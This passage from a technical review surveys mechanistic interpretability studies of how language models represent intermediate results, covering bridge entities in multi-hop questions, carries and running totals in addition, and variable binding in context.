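Early evidence that models form the bridge was modest. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to score how strongly the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" favoured his name. In about 70 percent of cases, the score was higher than when the prompt contained a different song or relation. Editing the hidden state to raise the score moved the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 60 percent of cases.

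Guessing would give 50 percent on each test and 25 percent on both. Both effects occurred together in about 40 percent of cases, which is roughly what two unrelated effects would produce at their separate rates ($0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$). Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23 percent of types, more than 80 percent of prompts showed evidence of the full two-step route. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

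Biran and colleagues proposed that the second hop is weak because the bridge can arrive too late. If a model keeps many of its facts in earlier layers, a late bridge reaches layers that no longer hold the fact about Lennon's marriage. To find where each entity becomes readable, they used Patchscopes, in which the model generates a description of a copied hidden state. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first became readable at the end of the song's name around layer 8, and the answer at the last token around layer 17.

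To test this, they took questions that a model got wrong although it could recall both facts. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there. This back-patching gives the model a second pass through the layers in between. For up to 66 percent of the failed questions, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

That figure is an upper limit, because it uses the best layers for each question, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs to choose from at each position. The readouts are also only weak evidence that the bridge appears late when a model fails. In four of the six models, it appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones, by 0.2 to 3 layers on average, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

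### Letting lower layers read higher ones

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that lateness was only part of the problem. They put the relations in the opposite order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Maria and the answer is Leopold. Llama 2 7B correctly answered 52.3 percent of 568 such questions about people and named the bridge in 42.4 percent. In the remaining 5.3 percent, it skipped the first relation and named, for example, Mozart's own wife.

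The word "spouse" comes after "mother", so the hidden states at "mother" are the same as in the simpler prompt "Mozart's mother is", where the upper layers prepare to output "Maria". On failed questions, the last token draws heavily on those states at around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers begin to look up Maria's spouse, which raises the score for "Leopold", but the copied states raise the score for "Maria" more. The second lookup is late, as Biran and colleagues proposed, and must also compete with the result of the first.

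Back attention gives the lookup more layers. The model first completes an ordinary forward pass. A new attention unit then compares the states $h_s$ at a lower layer with the states $h_t$ that the first pass produced higher up:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_s W^Q)(h_t W^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W^V W^O.$$

The matrices $W$ are the unit's own weights, and $d'$ is the size of the vectors it compares. The model adds $B$ to the input of the lower layer and runs again from there. Unlike back-patching, this lets information move between positions, and training determines what to bring back.

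Yu and colleagues froze several language models and trained only this unit, at layer 6. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9 to 34.6 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. The baseline models had no training on the task, so some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of question. The route the unit learned is more informative than the accuracy gain. On the Mozart prompt, it brought states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, which is the route needed if the diagnosis is right.

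*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) later tested the timing without any training. The experiment used questions that describe the bridge, as in "the country of citizenship of" some person. It replaced the state at the end of the description with one from the same model reading "This is about" followed by the bridge's name. In early to middle layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent across the models, compared with 22–34 percent when the question named the bridge. In late layers the replacement failed. The bridge therefore has to be in place by the middle of the network for the second lookup to use it.

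Shi's work also suggests that a readout can miss the intermediate entity. For 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly, the logit lens ranked the entity in its top ten tokens 78 percent of the time at the point where the model states it. At the end of a description of the same entity, across layers 8 to 26, the figure was at most 0.1 percent. Yet the model combined its own facts about half the time, so the bridge entity was presumably there in a form that the logit lens can't read.

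### Swapping the bridge

The J-lens reads such states better, and its vectors allow a direct test of whether the model uses the bridge. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-hop prompts that the unedited model nearly always answers correctly. They used these vectors to swap each bridge for a random alternative of the same kind, such as one country for another. The answer that fits the new bridge became the model's most likely output in 54 percent of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

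Such a precise change is hard to explain by a shortcut. If the model went straight from the question to a memorised answer, swapping the bridge would leave the answer unchanged or damage it, not produce the correct answer to a different question. The unsuccessful swaps are ambiguous, because the model may have used a shortcut on those prompts, or the J-lens vector may have captured too little of the bridge for the edit to work.

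Bridge swaps have a head start of about 17 percent over answer swaps. As with spider and ant, this is evidence against a hidden copy of the answer in the bridge's vector. The timing also fits Shi's finding that a bridge has to appear by the middle layers.

These swaps use J-lens vectors, so they can't show whether the rest of the model's representation of the bridge would work as well. For a set of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each bridge without the lens. They averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply the same bridge through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all bridges. Varying the questions keeps any single answer from dominating the vector. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder.

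| Part of the bridge vector swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the bridge's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space component did as well as the raw J-lens vectors, which scored 60 percent on the same prompts. The remainder holds most of the variance but changed the answer less than half as often. That effect mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from altering the bridge's coordinates in J-space. The remainder apparently works by causing those layers to write the new bridge into J-space, where the second lookup reads it.

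### Answers that appear before the bridge

If each hop has its own block of layers, the answer should never become readable before the bridge it depends on. In January 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions for which the model got the full answer and every separate fact right. The results for Llama 3 were:

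| Hops | First bridge readable at the subject (mean layer) | Answer readable at the last token (mean layer) | Questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

A layer-order inversion occurs when the answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate entity. Two-hop questions show no inversion on average, which is why earlier work found the expected order. But when both entities were readable, over a third of individual two-hop questions had an inversion (last column), and inversions are the usual case with four hops.

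A step that needs the bridge can't come before it, so in these cases either the early answer didn't come from the bridge, or Patchscopes missed the bridge when it first formed. Liu and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their account, MLPs in shallow layers recall many facts related to the text so far, both at the subject and at later tokens. The wording of a question can trigger recall of likely answers at the last token before the model has worked through the chain. Attention in deeper layers then selects the answer from what the model has recalled.

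Leaving out minor routes, they write the probability of the right answer as a sum over a chain of $n$ lookups and a direct route:

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{chain}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) + P(\text{direct})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}).$$

Suppose the model chains lookups half the time and answers directly the other half. Each lookup succeeds with probability 0.8, and direct answers are right 30 percent of the time regardless of the number of hops. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.64 for two hops and 0.41 for four, so the direct route accounts for 32 percent of the right answers at two hops and 42 percent at four. Inversions would also become more common with more hops, because longer chains fail more often and direct answers make up a larger share of the successes.

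On this account, back-patching, which copies a late state into an early layer, could also help by strengthening the early recall of the answer rather than by giving a delayed second lookup more time. Back-patching alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Patchscopes readings from shallow layers sometimes contain common entities, such as countries, by chance. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90 percent of readings least similar to the question, the average gap at four hops in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. In GPT-J, the answer did not precede the first bridge on average, even at four hops, where only 42 questions qualified.

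Liu and colleagues also tested causation by replacing single hidden states with states from a run in which noise had corrupted the subject, then measuring the drop in the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, the shallow states at the last tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the shallow states at the last tokens mattered much less than those at the subject. So although Llama 3 shows the clearest inversion, its early states at the end of the question seem to have less influence on the output. An early answer in Llama 3 may be a guess that later layers confirm or replace.

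One hop per block of layers therefore still describes the most common way a model answers a two-hop question. Some two-hop answers may be computed differently, and a four-hop question may not pass through four such blocks.

### Knowing both facts and still failing

Lateness doesn't explain why a model can combine some pairs of facts and not others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026). They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, so they controlled everything the model had seen. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95 percent of the facts. The other 5 percent never appeared in a two-hop question.

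The model learned to answer new questions whose two facts had both appeared in other two-hop questions. Much later in training, it also improved on questions whose first hop used a held-out fact. But when the second hop used one, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, even though the model could reliably recall that fact on its own.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between layers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the bridge by about layer 5, and the upper layers then have to retrieve the second fact. They learned to do this only for facts that served as second hops in training. In the opening example, the lower layers can get from the word "Lennon" to Yoko Ono, but the upper layers never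 learned to get there from an internal representation of Lennon.

Several tests support this explanation. In a two-hop question, the researchers replaced the layer-5 state for the bridge entity with a state from an unrelated fact whose answer is the same entity. As training continued, the model answered correctly more often after this swap, and the improvement tracked its accuracy on new questions. The lower layers had thus come to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact led to it, which rules out a faulty bridge representation as the cause of the remaining failures.

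They also fitted a single matrix to predict the final state from the layer-5 state. For separate facts the fit was almost perfect, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions, where those layers still have to compute part of the answer.

In the strongest test, Zhang and colleagues further trained the upper layers on the held-out facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been getting wrong.

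They then trained a looped version, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so facts stored in the bottom half are also available in the top half. Accuracy rose to 97 percent when only the second fact was held out, and to 84 percent when both were. The cosine similarity between the layer-5 state for a bridge entity and the layer-1 state for that entity's own token rose from about zero to 0.81. Gains were smaller on natural-language questions, where a looped Llama-style model reached 74 and 62 percent. More loops allow much longer chains. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports models that solve up to 25 hops in ten loops when the number of loops is varied during training.

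Shi found a complementary failure in ordinary pretrained models. A model fine-tuned on a new fact, such as a change in someone's citizenship, can state it almost without fail. But when the new fact is the first hop and an old fact is the second, accuracy is only about 30 percent, compared with just over 50 percent for chains of the model's original facts. Here the second lookup works, but the bridge is wrong. In the middle layers, the representation of the person's country still resembles the old country about as much as it did before fine-tuning. Inserting the model's own representation of the new country raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent, while inserting one of an unrelated country gave at most 20 percent.

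So two models can fail the same kind of question for different reasons. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the correct bridge reaches layers that don't hold the second fact, while in Shi's, the layers hold the second fact but receive the wrong bridge. A readout at the bridge could reveal the problem in Shi's model but not in Zhang and colleagues', where the bridge looks correct.

### Where the evidence agrees and where it parts

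For two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, the methods give largely consistent results. Readouts show the bridge in the hidden states, usually before the answer, and swaps show that many answers depend on it. The Dallas graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a Texas step between the question and Austin, alongside a direct edge from Dallas. The individual inversions in Liu and colleagues' data are what one would expect if models use both kinds of route. These results don't show how often the shortcut alone would have been enough.

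Results for longer chains don't agree in this way. In Liu and colleagues' readouts, the final answer appeared before the first bridge in most four-hop questions, while the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order when Opus 4.5 worked out a three-step sum. The models and lenses differ, but so do the tasks. The capital of a person's country is much easier to guess than the result of an arbitrary sum. Attribution graphs do little to settle the order, because cross-layer transcoders can leave steps out of a path.

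The four-hop questions themselves may also be at fault. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41 percent of those whose separate facts it knew, while much larger models correctly answered at most 12 percent of the chains that Detkov and colleagues had screened. The two sets differ in other ways, but Liu and colleagues chose questions by whether the model answered them correctly, which doesn't remove the ones it could guess. Some of the inversions may therefore come from questions that didn't require a chain.

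Researchers could repeat the swap experiment on screened four-hop questions, this time swapping the first bridge. If the final answer changes to match the new bridge, the model worked through the chain and the early readout was a guess. If the answer stays the same while the bridge is plainly readable, the model probably reached it some other way.

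## Carries and running totals in arithmetic

Addition is a cleaner test than multi-hop questions because the right algorithm is known, every problem has one answer, and researchers can generate as many problems as they need. The algorithm also has an obvious intermediate quantity, the carry from the units column, which is added to the tens column and does not appear separately in the answer.

To add 47 and 36 by hand, start with the units: 7 + 6 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 3 = 7, and the carry makes 8. The answer is 83. A model that gets this right might hold any of these values:

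| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the units digits | 13 |
| Carry into the tens column | 1 |
| Sum of the tens digits, before the carry | 7 |
| Units digit of the answer | 3 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 8 |
| Rough size of the answer | about 80 |
| Whole answer | 83 |

The first three are intermediate quantities in the schoolbook method, and the digits 3 and 8 are parts of the output. If the model follows this method, setting only the carry to 0 should change its answer from 83 to 73.

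The way a model splits numbers into tokens determines how much of an answer it must compute at once. Llama 3 models treat any number up to 999 as a single token, so they must compute an answer in that range in one forward pass. Qwen3 and Gemma models write one digit at a time from the left, so they must compute the carry into the tens column before writing the units digit.

### When sums and carries become readable

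Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that gets 97 percent of additions of up to six digits right. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 347+231 =", just before the model writes its answer.

Yan tested for carries using three-digit additions, with 1,000 problems for each column, half of them with a carry. Probe accuracy began to climb from 50 percent around layer 14 and was close to 100 percent by layer 19 in all three columns. Sums became readable at about the same depth. The accuracy of probes choosing between ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, rose sharply around layer 16 and levelled off near 100 percent from layer 19. Probes for the individual digits of the answer did well only after layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct answer first ranked top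 between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

Yan interprets this as a sequence in which the model computes carries and the sum, then represents the result digit by digit, and finally prepares the output. The middle step is less certain than this suggests, because some of the gap between layers 19 and 28 may come from the probes. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the probes for those sums were already decoding a digit at layer 19. They also had 4,000 examples for each range, compared with 1,000 for the digit probes, which had to work on sums of every size.

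It's also unclear whether the model computes the carries that the probes find. The carry out of the units column is a simple combination of three digits:

$$\text{carry} = \frac{7 + 6 - 3}{10} = 1.$$

If the hidden state encodes the units digits of both numbers and of the answer, a linear probe can compute the carry from them. The carry out of the hundreds column is even easier to compute, because it is 1 exactly when the sum is at least 1,000. The answer is also readable by layer 19, so the probes could have derived the carries from it. Yan calls the study correlational and proposes patching as a next step.

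### A carry that was probably the tens digit

Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Yan's model, and on Gemma-2 2B. They used interchange interventions on the carry to compare each model with the schoolbook algorithm. They searched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the second number. Their methods included distributed alignment search (DAS), which could pick any 16 directions to swap.

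One set of problem pairs isolated the carry by matching a problem that has one, such as 17 + 75 = 92, with a problem that doesn't, such as 11 + 71 = 82. If a patch from the second problem into the first transfers only the absence of a carry, the model should answer 82 instead of 92. In Llama, patches at the last token in the middle layers had this effect, which is consistent with the carry being represented there.

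But 82 is also the answer to the second problem. In all these pairs, the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so a patch that copied the tens digit would have passed as well. Random pairs can separate the two explanations:

| Original problem | Patch comes from | Answer if the patch copies the carry | Answer if it copies the tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 |
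| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

The effect vanished with random pairs. Mueller and colleagues call this a total failure and conclude that the middle layers probably hold the tens digit of the answer.

DAS produced the predicted answer in 65 percent of cases at Llama's best layer, averaged over both kinds of pair. But a patch that copied only the tens digit would average just over 50 percent, because it would succeed on all the pairs designed to isolate the carry and on fewer than a tenth of the random ones. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of a carry in Llama and describe the Gemma results as no better than chance.

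This case shows that an output can be mistaken for an intermediate quantity even after a causal test. Patching the supposed carry changed the answer to exactly the number the algorithm predicted, and the pairs looked well chosen because they differed in the carry and kept much else the same. But an early copy of the output will pass any swap test in which the output always changes along with the variable under study.

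The models may still represent a carry somewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it could be stored in a non-linear form, which their methods would miss. They also searched at only two token positions.

### Adding by rotation

A model could also add without ever forming a separate carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, each step from one number to the next is a tenth of a turn, so 7, 47 and 87 share a position. For numbers $a$ from 0 to 99, they approximate the hidden state as

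$$h_a \approx C\,\left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

with one cosine and one sine for each period $T$. The matrix $C$ maps these nine numbers into the stream. Together, the straight line and the four circles form what they call a generalised helix.

A model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle with period 10, 47 is at 7/10 of a turn and 36 is at 6/10. The total is 13/10, which is the same position as 3/10, so the last digit is 3. On a circle with period 100, the positions 47/100 and 36/100 add up to 83/100. This total already includes the ten represented by the full turn dropped on the first circle, so the model doesn't have to pass a carry between the circles.

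Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's approximation of the hidden state for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

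In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then compute the sum's position on the helix, and MLPs in later layers turn that position into an output token. The important neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly read the positions of the two numbers, while those in later layers mainly read the position of the sum.

The helix position of the sum is just the answer in another form, though, so finding it doesn't reveal an intermediate step. The rotation itself would need something like

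$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this computation in the model. They also found that the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and say that rotation may be one of several methods that models combine.

### Separate neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Modular Arithmetic* that models handle the units, tens and hundreds with different groups of neurons. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Olmo 2 7B, which write a three-digit answer as one token, so the output format doesn't force these models to work digit by digit.

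They measured how well each MLP neuron's activity distinguished between additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then swapped the activity of the neurons for one column between two problems, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. Copying the activity of the units neurons from the second problem into the first should change 578 to 573.

In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51 percent of trials for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates in the 70B model were roughly half as high. When the original answer lost probability in the 8B model, most of it went to answers with the intended digit changed, but some went to answers in which other digits had changed too. So each group is fairly specific to one digit, but the groups are not fully independent.

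These problems had no carries. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The units digit should become 2, because 7 + 5 = 12. If the units neurons also send a carry to the tens, the answer should be 582, and if they don't, it should be 572. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of answers without the carry, like 572, rose far more than that of answers with it, like 582. The same happened with carries from the tens to the hundreds.

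Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. This result is somewhat less surprising because they chose the neurons using problems without carries, so they could not have selected a neuron that responds only to a carry. The test therefore shows that the neurons that set the units digit mostly don't pass on a carry, but it provides little evidence about where the model computes the carry.

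### A carry with decimal places

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B on additions of three ten-digit numbers, which it often gets wrong. For the column at position $p$, counted from the left, they define the carry potential as

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

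where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. In 47 + 36, the potential for the tens column is 13/10 = 1.3, which rounds down to a carry of 1. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51.

If the model's estimate of this potential is slightly noisy, it should get the carry wrong mainly when the potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues assume normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and derive

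$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of the potential and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, a potential of 1.51 almost never causes an error, while a potential of 1.96 causes one about 21 percent of the time.

Qwen3-4B's mistakes fit this curve well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and an estimated noise $\sigma$ of 0.05. The estimated $\sigma$ grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At the digit position studied most closely, 93 percent of wrong digits were off by one, as expected if these errors usually come from a wrong carry and not a wrong column sum. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same clustering of errors.

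This evidence comes from the model's answers, so it does not depend on a probe or patch. But other mechanisms could produce a similar pattern. Baeumel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models look only one digit ahead when they work out a carry. Such a model would also make most of its errors near whole numbers, where more distant columns decide the carry. The errors therefore show that the model's information about carries is imprecise, but not that it stores a continuous potential.

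Wen and colleagues also intervened on the final layer by pushing states along the line between the average state for writing 4 after a carry of 1 and the average state for writing 5 after a carry of 2. In their examples, a small push changed a wrong 5 with a potential of 1.96 to a 4, while a 5 with a potential of 2.36 needed a push about five times as large.

All these examples had column sums ending in 3, so changing the carry always changed the output digit too. At the final layer, a push towards "5 after a carry of 2" is also a push towards writing 5. The first set of pairs in Mueller and colleagues' test had the same problem.

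In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry potential, then overrode digits that didn't fit the two readings. With some tolerance for noise, this raised digit accuracy from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a version without that tolerance, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. The carry information is therefore the weaker of the two.

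However, the column sum and the model's output digit both become much more readable around layer 24 of 36, and the error in reading the carry potential drops at the same layer, so the layer-by-layer readings don't show the carry appearing first. The model could be computing these values almost together, or the probes could be deriving some of them from the others.

### Two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

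Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 = 95. They found two parallel routes, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit.

The last digits, 6 and 9, add up to a number ending in 5. If the rough estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. The same is true of any estimate between 90 and 100, so the estimate can be off by almost 5 without affecting the answer. This scheme has no separate representation of the carry, but the estimate still has to take enough account of the 6 and the 9 to rule out 85, which is the result without the carry.

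### Which accounts can be true together

The rotation account fits well with Haiku's two routes. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 can supply the last digit, and the straight line and the circle with period 100 can supply the rough size. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so a model that represents angles imprecisely would do better to use the period-10 circle for the last digit and the period-100 circle for size.

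Neurons for separate digits may share some of this mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the units group that responds to whether the sum is even, as a circle with period 2 would. But the results of their carry test don't fit the way Haiku combines its two routes. If a swap changed the last digit to 2 and left a size estimate of about 578 alone, Haiku's method would give 582, the nearest number ending in 2, but the swaps favoured answers like 572. This suggests that Llama 3 8B sets the tens digit separately from the units.

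The carry potential is also a rough estimate of size, but it covers only the columns to the right of the digit the model is about to write. A model that writes its answer digit by digit needs such an estimate at every step, whereas Llama 3 needs the size of the whole answer at once. Some of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from differences in tokenisation.

A model cannot add correctly if it processes each digit completely independently. The tens digit of 47 + 36 is 8 and that of 47 + 32 is 7, although the tens digits being added are the same. Information about the units must therefore affect the tens. None of the accounts has isolated a single yes-or-no carry like the one in the schoolbook method. An estimate of size could provide this information instead, as it seems to in Haiku.

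### Running totals in a longer sum

In a calculation with several steps, the intermediate values are easier to tell apart from the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to Claude Opus 4.5 as it completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The top-ranked number is first 21, then 42, then 49 in successively deeper layers, and patching confirmed the depths at which they appear.

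This is better evidence of an intermediate step than the carry readings are, because 21 and 42 peak before the answer does, whereas carries become readable at about the same depth as the answer. The two totals also lead to different predictions, since changing 21 to 20 should give 47 and changing 42 to 41 should give 48.

The same work includes an example where the model's next output isn't the result of the calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" later still. In the last layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. Since the model was about to write "edly", "seven" can't have been an early prediction of the next token.

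These traces show the running totals but not how the model performs each addition. Even 4 + 17 involves a carry, and the appearance of 21 doesn't show whether the model used rotation, a rough estimate or some other method.

J-lens swaps are also less reliable for numbers than the ordered totals might suggest. Swaps of number words often failed, although a swap did change the line length the model reported. The others may have failed because the J-lens vectors for number tokens don't align with the representation the model uses to compute.

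The helix offers one possible explanation for such a mismatch. If Claude also stores numbers on several circles, swapping the vectors for two number words might change the positions on some circles but not others. Later layers would then receive a mixture of two numbers. This is speculation, since Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Claude, but researchers could test it by swapping fitted circle positions instead of J-lens vectors.

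## Variable binding and changing states

The intermediate values in the previous section's sums are numbers. Many tasks also require a model to keep a record, called a binding, of which value belongs to which name in the current context. To run the program "a=5, b=a, print b", a model has to connect b to a, and a to 5. To complete "The apple is in Box 1, the peach is in Box 2. Box 2 contains the", it has to connect Box 2 to the peach.

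A model has to store which value goes with which box, as well as the values themselves. If the apple and the peach trade places, the text still mentions the same two boxes and the same two fruits, so a model that stored only a list of them would have the same list for both texts. The model can't have learned this pairing in training, because it first appears in the text. Unlike the link between Dallas and Texas, which a model can store in its weights, the link between Box 2 and the peach exists only in its hidden states.

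### Matching tags

An early account of how models store the pairing comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They proposed that a model marks each pair with an abstract tag, or binding ID. If a text places Alice in the French capital and then Bob in the Thai one, Alice and France get tag 0, and Bob and Thailand get tag 1. When a question asks about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. In the simplest version, the tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the name $e$ or the value $a$:

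$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $k$ is the number of the tag. If this is right, researchers can isolate the tags by averaging. The average state of the second country in many such texts, minus the average state of the first, leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, because the particular countries average out. Adding this difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand should exchange their tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok.

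Feng and Steinhardt tried this in LLaMA 30B and scored the answers against the original text:

| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. Exchanging both sets of tags makes them match again, and the correct answers return, whereas an edit that merely damaged the hidden states would do more damage when applied twice. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also carry over between tasks. With three pairs, tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for the task's own tags and 33 percent for guessing.

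The mechanism isn't universal, since one question-answering task relied on linking names directly to values, without an abstract tag. The main experiments also used only two or three pairs.

### Order, words and pointers

The obvious candidate for a tag is the pair's place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this is enough when a list has 20 entries. They used interchange interventions with pairs of prompts in which each possible mechanism predicts a different answer. Take this shortened original prompt:

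"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copy the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt into the original run, just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied state holds | Answer in the original run |
|---|---|
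| Order: the second entry | jam |
| Word: the entry that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Pointer: the place of the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that selects an entry | tea |

In Gemma-2 2B, order almost entirely determined the answer for entries at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were neighbours of the entry that order would have picked, so the order signal seems to become less precise there. Words and pointers identify one entry, and the model relies on them more where order is unreliable.

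Which method the model uses depends on where the answer appears within its entry. Attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" can't include anything about tea. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can therefore search for an item whose state contains information about Tim. That search fails for "Who loves tea?", where the model needs a pointer to Tim that it has obtained through "tea".

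Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of entry $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that order, word and pointer select. Order contributes a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ is greatest for middle entries, and the other two each contribute a single spike. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predicting exactly one entry from order alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all 20 entries as equally likely (0.50). The mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

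Testing whether the state holds a pointer requires a separate experiment, because copying a pointer to "pie" and copying the answer "pie" have the same effect on the model's output. The researchers changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the original prompt. Copying the state at the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the state held a pointer, since the original prompt has no "cod" to point to. Copying the state one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so by then the state held the answer itself.

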